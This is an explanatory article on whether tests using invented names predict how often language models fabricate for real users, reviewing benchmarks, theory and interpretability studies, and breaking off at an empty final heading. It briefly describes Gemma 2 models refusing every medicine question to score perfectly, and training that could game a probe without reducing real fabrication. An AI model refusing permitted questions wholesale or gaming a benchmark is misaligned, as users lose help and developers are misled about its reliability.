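# Do tests with invented names predict how often language models fabricate for real users?

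## What the probes measure and what it would mean for them to predict

Large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by continuing patterns learned from a very large body of writing. They answer many factual questions correctly, but sometimes they state invented details as fact, such as a founding date, a court case or a plant's habitat. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though they define that word in several ways, and fabrication is the plainer term.

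One way to measure fabrication is with a fictitious-entity probe, a question about something that does not exist. A tester makes up the name of a person, species, product or paper, checks that nothing real has that name, and asks a model to describe it. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying that the thing is unknown or may not exist.

Real users mostly ask about real things, so a probe score matters to them only if it also predicts how models answer those questions. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) argue that their collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names can serve as a proxy for rare real concepts. Whether they are right is a question of predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts the outcome people want to know about.

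### How a probe works

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, includes a task called NonExistentRefusal that shows the usual design. Its two subtasks differ in where the invented names come from.

The MixedEntities subtask makes up names by recombining real ones. The testers take animal, plant and bacteria names from a taxonomic database of over 145,000 records, and medicine names from a list of 250,000 drugs. They swap words between names and check each result against the same source. This gives 2,000 nonexistent names in each of the four groups, which they use in prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica."

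GeneratedEntities covers businesses, events and product brands, for which no complete register exists. Language models make up the names in response to requests for help with naming, for example, a new shop or a historical event in a work of fiction. One result is a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often identify their own inventions as invented, so the testers use three models from different companies. Two propose names and the third combines them. The testers then search the web to confirm that nothing real has the name. There are three sets of 650 names each.

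Every name goes into one of ten sentence templates, like "What do you know about the restaurant X?" These are presupposing questions, which take the thing's existence for granted. The wording makes a difference. Jung and Gonen found that six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked outright whether an invented concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

Bang and colleagues use another language model to judge whether each answer treats the invented thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions where the answer does, so lower is better. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 94.77% of a sample of 440 answers. The average rate ranged from about 7% to 86% across thirteen models.

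The judge gives only a yes or no verdict, which loses some information. A Claude model described the nonexistent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could offer with confidence. The hedge is somewhat useful to a reader, but the model still accepted the plant as real. The judge's instructions also count an answer as an abstention if the model reports finding nothing on a made-up hermit crab but then describes the crab's supposed genus. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or nonexistent information about related concepts in 17.2% of them. A model with a false acceptance rate of zero could therefore still fabricate some information.

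A model can also get a low fabrication rate by refusing to answer. The Gemma 2 models in the HalluLens tests refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so they scored 0% on invented medicines. Users want a model to be selective, abstaining on unknown things while still answering about known ones. A probe that uses only invented names can't measure this, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

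### Why developers like invented names

The main advantage of invented names is that nobody has to write an answer key. Any detail a model gives about something that does not exist is fabricated, so the tester only has to notice whether it gave one. Checking claims about real things takes far more work. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two annotators took around ten hours to label about 120 claims from ten model answers about research papers, because they had to read the papers first.

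A developer can also easily generate new names for every evaluation, so the test cannot leak into training data and stop being useful.

Invented names also let researchers control what the model could have learned. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular model's training data included an obscure real entity (a person, work, place or term that exists but appears rarely in training data). *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for using synthetic names instead of obscure real ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which introduces a measure of how well models recognise particular people and projects, uses invented names to estimate the score from guessing alone. That score was 0.02 or less for invented people and software.

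For invented papers it was 0.06, because a descriptive title reveals the topic. A model can then make a plausible guess at the subject and venue, which the judge cannot always refute. The rule that every detail must be fabricated works best for names that describe nothing, so it is less reliable for probes about citations.

Jung and Gonen assume that a concept does not exist if its exact wording never occurs in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). They acknowledge that a real term could be missing from the corpus, or could have entered the language after its 2023 cutoff. This seems a small problem for tens of thousands of odd-sounding compounds, but it would be a larger one for a probe built on ordinary personal names.

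### What the score stands in for

People who read a probe score as a measure of fabrication in general are asking it to stand for at least three different things.

Fabrication about obscure real entities is the kind closest to what the probes measure. A user might ask about a painter who shows only in local galleries, or a paper with a few dozen citations. The question resembles a probe because it supplies an unfamiliar name. But when the name is real, a correct answer is acceptable as well as an abstention, and the model may have learned some facts about the painter and not others.

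Requests for citations resemble the probe even less. The user supplies no name and asks for sources or, in an example from Fan and colleagues, for "five Scala libraries" that do a certain job. The model has to produce the names itself, so the question contains no strange name to prompt caution. The model can also cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain, an error with no counterpart in the probe. In another example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

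Other questions concern ordinary facts about well-known subjects, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The answer was almost certainly in the model's training data, and abstention counts as a failure. Bang and colleagues test this ability separately, with one task for short answers and another for long ones, because they attribute these errors to the model badly reproducing information it had, whereas NonExistentRefusal deals with information it never had. They therefore do not present NonExistentRefusal as a complete measure. They list real-world applicability among the criteria for a good benchmark, and say NonExistentRefusal meets it because its topics and scenarios are varied. That variety supports a claim about coverage, but it does not show that models with low false acceptance rates fabricate less for users.

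There is some reason to expect the three to diverge. *HALoGEN* (2025), which tested 14 models across a range of domains, found that no single domain strongly predicted how much models hallucinate in the others.

### Four meanings of "predict"

Even with the target fixed, the claim that a probe predicts fabrication can mean four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Prediction might mean that the probe gives the absolute rate of fabrication in use. A model that accepts 10% of invented names might fabricate in 1%, 10% or 30% of its answers to real users. Finding the actual rate requires counting fabrications in the model's answers to production traffic, the prompts that real users send to a deployed system.

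A weaker claim is that the probe ranks models correctly, so a model that does better on it also fabricates less in use. This would be enough for a customer choosing between two products. Supporting it would take a set of models measured both on the probe and in use, with the same or nearly the same ranking on each. A probe could rank models perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often they fabricate in use.

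Developers tend to care about change in one model. Suppose a company trains its model to decline invented names, and the false acceptance rate falls from 30% to 5%. Comparing different models cannot show whether fabrication about real things has fallen too. Models that differ on the probe also differ in size, training data and much else, so their scores on two tests may move together simply because better models do better on both. Training aimed at the probe can improve one score without changing the other. Bang and colleagues refer to the general danger of optimising narrowly for a benchmark as Goodhart's law. Only measurements of the same model before and after training can directly show whether the training also reduced fabrication about real things.

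Finally, someone might want to know the risk that a model's answer to a particular query is made up. The model's false acceptance rate is one number for the whole model, so it cannot separate safe answers from risky ones. That would require a measure that varies from query to query, such as the model's internal activity as it reads the name.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another, and a good deal of disagreement about probes comes from sliding between them.

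### The mix of queries

The link between a probe and the absolute rate is simple arithmetic. Sort users' queries into types. Then:

rate in use = sum over query types of (share of queries × fabrication rate on that type)

A probe measures how often a model fabricates when asked about things that do not exist. How much these questions contribute to the overall fabrication rate for real users also depends on how often users ask them, and other types of question may contribute more.

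The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 2% of queries concern something nonexistent, 18% an obscure real entity and 80% something well known.

| Query type | Share of queries | Model A: fabrication rate | Model A: points added | Model B: fabrication rate | Model B: points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent | 2% | 5% | 0.1 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Obscure real | 18% | 40% | 7.2 | 25% | 4.5 |
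| Well known | 80% | 3% | 2.4 | 3% | 2.4 |
| All queries | 100% | | 9.7 | | 7.5 |

Model A scores much better on the probe than model B (5% against 30%), but it fabricates more often across all queries (9.7% against 7.5%). Compared with model B, its overall rate is half a point lower because of queries about nonexistent things, but 2.7 points higher because of queries about obscure real entities, which the probe doesn't test.

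At these fabrication rates, model A fabricates less overall only when the share of queries about nonexistent things is more than 0.6 times the share about obscure real ones. If obscure real entities stay at 18% of traffic, questions about nonexistent things would have to exceed 10.8%. That could happen where users often misremember names, for instance, but neither HalluLens nor PhantomBench measures these shares in real traffic.

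The example shows only that such a reversal is possible, not how often real models look like A and B.

The rates in the formula must be shares of all queries of a type. Some benchmarks instead report errors as a share of attempted answers, which leaves out abstentions. On the short factual questions from Bang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 48% of its attempts wrong, but it refused to answer 83% of the questions, so its wrong answers came to about 8% of the total.

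### Two hypotheses about what a good score reflects

If models like A and B are rare, the probe is useful despite the arithmetic, because a model with a low fabrication rate on nonexistent things will usually have a low rate on obscure real ones too. Whether this holds depends on what makes a model abstain.

One hypothesis is that the probe measures a model's general tendency to abstain from answering when it has little or nothing to recall. That is the case for both invented species and barely documented real ones, so a model that has learned to abstain rather than make something up should do so for both. Jung and Gonen take this view. In their tests, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare concepts, compared with 0.322 for common ones.

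The rival hypothesis is that models respond to cues that only invented names carry. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on fabricated artworks and papers than on little-known real ones. They suggest that a fabricated item has no consistent footprint in the training data, while a niche item often leaves some traces. Those traces put the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where it has enough information to prompt a guess, and the guess is occasionally right. Other cues may be in the names themselves. For example, "Methods in Intelligent Human", a conference invented by Jung and Gonen, looks slightly off. When they had people rate their concepts, the raters judged the invented entities less specific than rare real ones, though there was no significant difference for the invented technical terms.

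HalluLens also contains a hint of the middle zone. Models accepted invented businesses and events more often when the testers placed them in moderately well-known cities and countries than in obscure or famous ones. (One sentence in the main text reverses this result, but the paper's explanation and appendix agree with it.) Bang and colleagues reason that a model can detect that it has no information about an obscure place, and has enough information about a famous one to detect that the business is missing. The comparison used only invented businesses and events, so it is only indirect evidence about real ones.

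The two hypotheses predict very different results if a developer trains model B until its false acceptance rate drops from 30% to 5%. If the training only taught the model to spot invented names, its overall rate drops from 7.5% to 7.0%. If the training made the model more likely to admit ignorance, and its rate on obscure real entities falls in the same proportion, from 25% to about 4%, its overall rate drops to about 3.3%.

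## How models recognise names, and where recognition fails

A model's training text never mentions an invented species, even to say that it does not exist. To decline a question about the species, the model must have some way to detect that gap. Statistical theory describes when such gaps lead to fabrication, and studies of the activity inside models describe how a model detects them.

### Facts that appear once in training

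In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) work out how often a base model should be expected to make errors. A base model has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one does not help you work out another.

The proof makes simplifying assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Each answer can be written in only one way. The training text contains no errors, though it sometimes says "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each question appears in that kind of text.

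Under these assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as fairly likely and how often those answers occur. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is close to zero in base models, because the standard training objective penalises this gap.

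For birthdays, m is 364. If 20% of a billion examples are singletons, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a well-calibrated base model gets at least 19% wrong. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%.

An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. The peer-reviewed version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which do not cause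 these unavoidable errors.

None of this makes fabrication inevitable in an assistant. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would imitate its training text very poorly. Companies train base models further before releasing them, and the bound does not limit how much that training can reduce fabrication.

### What the theory implies for a name

The theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate how much the training data missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably do not appear at all, and the model can only guess or abstain on those. The theorem does not mean that models get the once-seen facts themselves wrong, since a model could memorise every one of them and still satisfy the bound.

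If a real person's name never appears in the training data, the model has no basis for favouring any of 365 possible birthdays, so a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. An invented person's name also appears zero times. If only the number of appearances influenced the model, it would respond to both names in the same way, and a test with invented names would be a good proxy for one with real names missing from the training data.

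The theorem does not guarantee this, because every question in it has a correct answer and a question about an invented person's birthday has none. A model that could tell invented names from real ones it had never seen could therefore decline all questions about invented people without violating the bound. The 2023 bound assumes that the model has no such clue. *Innovation* restates the condition as every statement missing from the training data being equally likely to be true, or the probabilities differing by at most a fixed factor. Real names are less uniform than that, and an odd-sounding compound looks less likely to exist than an ordinary surname.

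Names that appear a few times raise a different problem, because the theory is based on counts of facts, and one name can be linked to several facts. Suppose a painter's name occurs five times in the training data. Four passages mention her city, one mentions her teacher and none gives her birth year. A model asked for her birth year has almost as little relevant information as it would for an invented painter, but her name was in its training data.

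A model that abstains whenever it lacks the particular fact will decline to give a year for both the invented painter and the real one. A model that abstains only when the name is unfamiliar will decline for the invented painter but make up a year for the real one. The two models would get the same score on a test with invented names.

### Why later training can leave guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues also suggest a reason why models still guess after companies have trained them to avoid fabrication. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average if there is any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

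Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess, with a 10% chance of being right, now has an expected score of −8.

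This incentive applies only to real names. Every question on an ordinary benchmark has an answer, so guessing about an obscure real entity occasionally earns a point, while guessing on a fictitious-entity probe never does. A developer who trained a model to do well on both could end up with one that declines invented names but guesses about obscure real ones. Kalai and colleagues do not test for this, which could happen only if the model had some internal way to tell the two kinds of name apart.

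### Signals for known and unknown names

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these numbers for a known-entity signal, meaning internal activity that marks a name as one the model can recall facts about. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each list down into a few active patterns out of many thousands. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists.

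They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models supply facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown entities.

The clearest directions were in the middle layers and worked across all four kinds of entity. One was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, while its counterpart was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented film, "20 Angry Men".

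The unknown entities in the dataset were real, but the direction that marked them also responded to made-up names. This is good evidence that models process invented and obscure real names partly in the same way. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity directions were more active on these too, although some titles may have overlapped with older text.

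The directions also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the smaller model, 100 questions about unknown entities while adding one direction or the other to its internal activity, a technique called steering. Adding the unknown-entity direction pushed refusals to almost 100%, and also made the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the model so that it could no longer produce activity along the unknown-entity direction.

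Part of the effect comes from how the model retrieves facts. Certain components, called attention heads, carry information from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they draw more heavily on known names. Steering the model towards "unknown" weakened this link even for famous names, so the signal affects recall as well as refusal.

These experiments leave out the cases that matter most for obscure real entities. If the model got one fact about a song right and several wrong, the song was labelled neither known nor unknown and was left out of the comparison. A player with two correct facts counted as known, even if the model got the rest wrong. The experiments therefore show that the directions separate the two ends of the range, but not what happens in between.

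Ferrando and colleagues also compared activity in a chat model, Gemma 2B, before right and wrong answers, using only questions the model had answered. A separate direction distinguished the two groups with a score of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. (The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the correct order.) This direction was most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. The model's activity therefore gives some indication that an answer will be wrong even when the model does not refuse, but the indication is far from reliable.

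### When a familiar name overrides the refusal

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model's internal features influence one another. Features here are patterns of activity that people can interpret, much like the directions above.

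When Claude 3.5 Haiku was only completing text, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. Any question to the assistant appears to activate these features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The model therefore declines by default and answers only if something suppresses the refusal.

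For Michael Jordan, the suppression came from "known entity" and "known answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by artificially activating those features on the Batkin question, and the model then named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

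Lindsey and colleagues then compared two real researchers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own group, the model said it had no reliable information about a specific one. When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

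The Batson case supports the view that models treat obscure real names much as they treat invented ones. The Karpathy case shows that a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the particular fact requested. It also fits the definition of an associated hallucination, a wrong answer caused by a strong but misleading association with the subject, because Karpathy and the paper are both connected with deep learning.

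Karpathy, however, is well known. An obscure real painter's name might trigger no more recognition than Batson's did, and the default refusal would then hold. The misfire is a risk when a name is familiar enough to weaken the refusal but the model has too few facts to answer from. This matches the middle zone that Fan and colleagues describe.

In a case that looks similar, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nobody examined the model's internal activity, so mistaken recognition of the name is only one possible explanation.

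The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also explains only part of the model's behaviour. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions needed far stronger activity than the model normally produces. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples come from those successes. Factors other than knowledge also influence these features. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on model internals, describes an "I don't know" feature that became more active when the model played a child, even on a question it could otherwise answer.

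### The relation in the question

A model can refuse to answer one question about a name and fabricate an answer to another question about the same name. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested this with SyntHal, a set of questions about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive, a landmark's country or a person's father. They put the questions to four models with seven or eight billion parameters and counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

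Their explanation depends on a property called linearity. A relation is linear if the same mathematical operation turns the model's internal representation of any subject into something close to its representation of the answer. For example, one operation works fairly well for matching all landmarks to their countries. This approach works much less well for matching companies to their chief executives, so the model has to rely more on what it learned about each company.

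Lu and colleagues measured linearity by fitting the operation on some real subject-answer pairs and testing it on others. The score is how much closer the operation brings the direction of the subject's representation to that of the answer's. In their examples, it was 0.94 for a landmark's country and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

They hypothesise that the formula also works on subjects that do not exist. When it is applied to the invented "Tedoso Hall", its output still falls among the countries, and one of the models answered "United States". Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate ranged from .58 to .84, depending on the model. Checks on two larger Mistral models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, gave correlations of .90 and .58.

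The correlation does not establish that linearity causes the fabrication. Linear relations often have few possible answers, as with continents, and a short list may make guessing easier however the model represents the relation. Lu and colleagues tried six sets of controls for the number and spread of answers, and linearity remained a significant predictor in five. In the sixth, which adjusted for the effective number of answers, the link was still positive but no longer significant (p = 0.088).

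Even without a settled cause, the differences between relations are a problem for anyone comparing probes. Two testers could use the same invented names and get different false acceptance rates because one asked about countries and the other about chief executives. The instructions that come with the question matter too, as SyntHal's average hallucination rates show:

| Model | Told to answer in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it does not know |
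|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Qwen did much worse than Gemma when told to be brief, but better when given no instruction. A buyer choosing between them would therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which version of the probe they used. The near-zero rates in the last column also show that these models could decline almost all the invented subjects, but how readily they did so depended on the prompt.

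Linearity also seems to affect the form of errors about real subjects, which Lu and colleagues tested with a second dataset. The more linear the relation, the more often wrong answers were of the right type, with correlations of .75 to .82. For example, a model might name the wrong country for a landmark, but still name a country. For less linear relations, models more often gave something of the wrong type or a person with no public record.

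In Lu and colleagues' tests, linear relations drew the most fabrication about invented subjects, but when models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on linear relations. Ranking question types by how often models fabricate about invented subjects could therefore mislead a developer about where real answers go wrong. The accuracy analysis left out refusals because a model might refuse for several reasons that the researchers could not separate.

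The real-subject results are somewhat noisy because valid answers were counted as wrong if they differed from the one in the dataset. The dataset also does not separate out obscure subjects, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds for them.

### Signals that fail to stop an answer

A model may also register that it should abstain and answer anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before producing its first word, a model gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Unknown". A positive difference favours answering, and the sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

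The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But it was still zero or above for 27% of them, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the result. The researchers describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

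That description is only partly right. An AUROC of 0.811 means that in almost one in five random pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable question, the model leans more towards answering the unanswerable one. Some of the errors therefore come from a weak signal. Turning up the abstention components to moderate strength cut by about a third the share of unanswerable questions that models leaned towards answering, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they leaned towards declining from 32% to 41.5%.

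Nguyen and colleagues found better evidence of unused information by training a small classifier on the activity of the model's individual components. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own lean, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. The improvement came from making better use of the same internal activity, without adding any facts.

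None of the three datasets in this work consists of invented names. One contains questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events or unsolved problems. The other two give the model a passage or set of documents that lacks the necessary information. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a made-up birth year for a real painter. Their results make it plausible that a model could detect an unfamiliar name and still describe it, but the same experiment still needs to be run on invented and obscure names.

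### From a mechanism to a rate

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old. Larger models might give different results, in either direction. Ferrando and colleagues saw weaker steering effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2-billion-parameter model. In the model families Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model was usually better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. But the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model declined only 32% of the SyntHal questions, so size alone did not prevent fabrication about invented names.

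A larger gap in the evidence concerns frequency. If recognition were a simple yes or no, the fabrication rate on obscure real entities would have two parts:

rate on obscure entities = (share of names not recognised × rate for those names) + (share recognised × rate for those names)

A test with invented names can at best estimate how often a model fabricates when it does not recognise a name. As a hypothetical example, suppose the test correctly puts that rate at 5%, and the model fabricates half the time when it recognises an obscure name. With the same test score, the model would fabricate for 9.5% of the obscure names that users mention if it recognised 10% of them, and for 36.5% if it recognised 70%.

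The studies of model internals do not measure how far scores on invented-name tests differ from rates of fabrication about obscure real entities. Ferrando and colleagues removed partly known entities from their data, and Lindsey and colleagues traced only one natural misfire of recognition, on the famous researcher Andrej Karpathy. Recognition is also probably a matter of degree, since the known-entity features were active for Karpathy but weaker than for Michael Jordan. The mechanism could therefore produce a large difference or a very small one.

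## Invented and obscure real names compared directly

Two papers from 2026 measured the size of that difference by asking the same models about both kinds of name. Fan and colleagues found that models struggle with obscure real things but not with invented ones. Jung and Gonen concluded that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones. Both can be true, because the first finding is about how often models abstain on each kind of name and the second is about whether the two abstention rates rise and fall together.

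### Real and invented artworks and papers

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven categories. The comparison uses four of these categories: invented artworks, real artworks by lesser-known artists who exhibit in local galleries, invented research papers, and real papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other three, on geography, history and science, aren't split into real and invented versions. For example, one history question is about who was the municipal archivist of Port-Lys in 1564. The researchers call this detail "extremely obscure or fabricated" without saying which.

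The real and invented items share question templates. The questions about papers cover the authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). One real paper, about people who donated blood plasma after recovering from COVID-19, has six citations. One invented title is "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials".

In both art and research, models abstained more often on the invented items and fabricated more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap pronounced but don't give its size in the text of their paper. With fifty questions per category, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, and two categories have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap appeared in two unrelated subjects, which makes chance a less likely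 explanation.

The names vary as well as the type of knowledge, so Fan and colleagues go a little too far in saying that the shared templates leave the type of knowledge as the only difference. An invented title may sound different from a real one, and nobody rated the titles for this. Two of the sample art questions ask about dimensions and gallery representation, which are not in the published list of templates.

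Their explanation, that real items leave traces that make a model more likely to guess, is therefore still a hypothesis. Real papers published after a model's training ended would be a good test, because they leave no traces but have titles as natural as those of other real papers. If models abstained on them as often as on invented papers, the traces would be the likely cause of the gap. If models fabricated as often as they do about niche papers, something in the invented titles would be the more likely cause. Ferrando and colleagues' test with songs suggests the first outcome, but it measured internal activity, not answers.

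The experiment also compared versions of the same model with and without thinking, a setting in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, abstained significantly more often with thinking on, especially on niche items. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that effective thinking makes a model better at identifying the limits of its knowledge. A test with only invented names would have missed much of GPT-5.2's improvement, because the change was larger on the real items.

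### Sixty thousand invented concepts

Jung and Gonen generated invented names automatically from 17 sets of real ones, covering medicine, science, law, events, creative works and places. To make a technical term, their program splits real words and joins the pieces, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with these new words, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event or a work, it adds a rarer word or phrase to a pattern common in such names, as in "Battle for" plus "Wagner".

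The program discarded any name that occurs in the 2.3-trillion-token corpus in any of four capitalisation styles. This left 62,411 names, about 36,900 terms and 25,500 entities. Some sound natural and others are odd, like "triathlon at the Shooting Championships". When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, its answer was North Tarrytown, New York.

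They put four kinds of question to six widely used open models, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, judge whether each answer was an abstention. Their hallucination rate is the share of answers that were not, which for invented names amounts to the false acceptance rate:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
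| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

Gemma 3 12B raises all the averages. Without it, the average false acceptance rate is 10.2% for questions about whether a thing exists and 22.8% for questions about what it means, which is still more than twice as high.

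Jung and Gonen attribute this to presupposition, which can only be part of the explanation. Questions about dates and places also presuppose existence, yet Llama 3.1 8B did better on those than when asked outright whether the thing was real. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or a place leaves less room for a plausible answer. In a further test on technical terms, questions about a term's origin, uses and relation to other concepts also drew more fabrication than questions about dates and places.

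All six models made more false acceptances on place questions than on date questions. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models more easily fill in some relations, such as a landmark's country, for a subject that does not exist.

The kind of name mattered at least as much as the question. When asked what the names meant, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 2.9% of the invented shows and exhibitions but 38.2% of the invented diseases. Using its score to predict how it handles obscure real things would therefore require knowing which kinds of things users ask about.

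### The comparison with rare concepts

To test whether invented concepts behave like rare ones, Jung and Gonen took real concepts from the same kinds of source and counted how often each occurred in the corpus. They called a concept rare if it had at most 15 exact matches and common if it had at least 500. They then compared 1,000 rare terms and 1,193 rare entities with 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented entities.

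They used eight models: the six in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's developers trained it on this corpus, so the counts show what was in its training data. For the other seven models, the counts are only estimates of what was in their training data.

Each model got four kinds of question about terms and four about entities. For each of the 64 combinations of model and question type, the researchers calculated one abstention rate for invented concepts and another for rare ones. The correlation of 0.755 is between these two sets of rates, and the correlation of 0.322 is between the rates for invented and common concepts.

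They also looked at how models abstain, sorting abstentions into five styles:

- admitting uncertainty or a lack of knowledge
- suggesting that the name is a mistake for something else
- asking for more context
- breaking the name into parts and guessing from those
- declining to give the requested detail while still treating the thing as real

Most models used these styles in similar proportions for invented and rare concepts. The last style made up a larger share of responses for common concepts. For example, a model might say that a well-known concept has no particular date of origin, which is often correct.

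The similarity in style is perhaps the better evidence that models process the two kinds of name alike. A model that was cautious about everything could produce correlated abstention rates, but general caution would not by itself explain why it expresses that caution one way for rare and invented concepts and another way for common ones. This evidence covers only the cases where the model abstained, so it doesn't show how often the model fails to abstain on obscure names, or what it then makes up.

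### What a correlation in abstention leaves open

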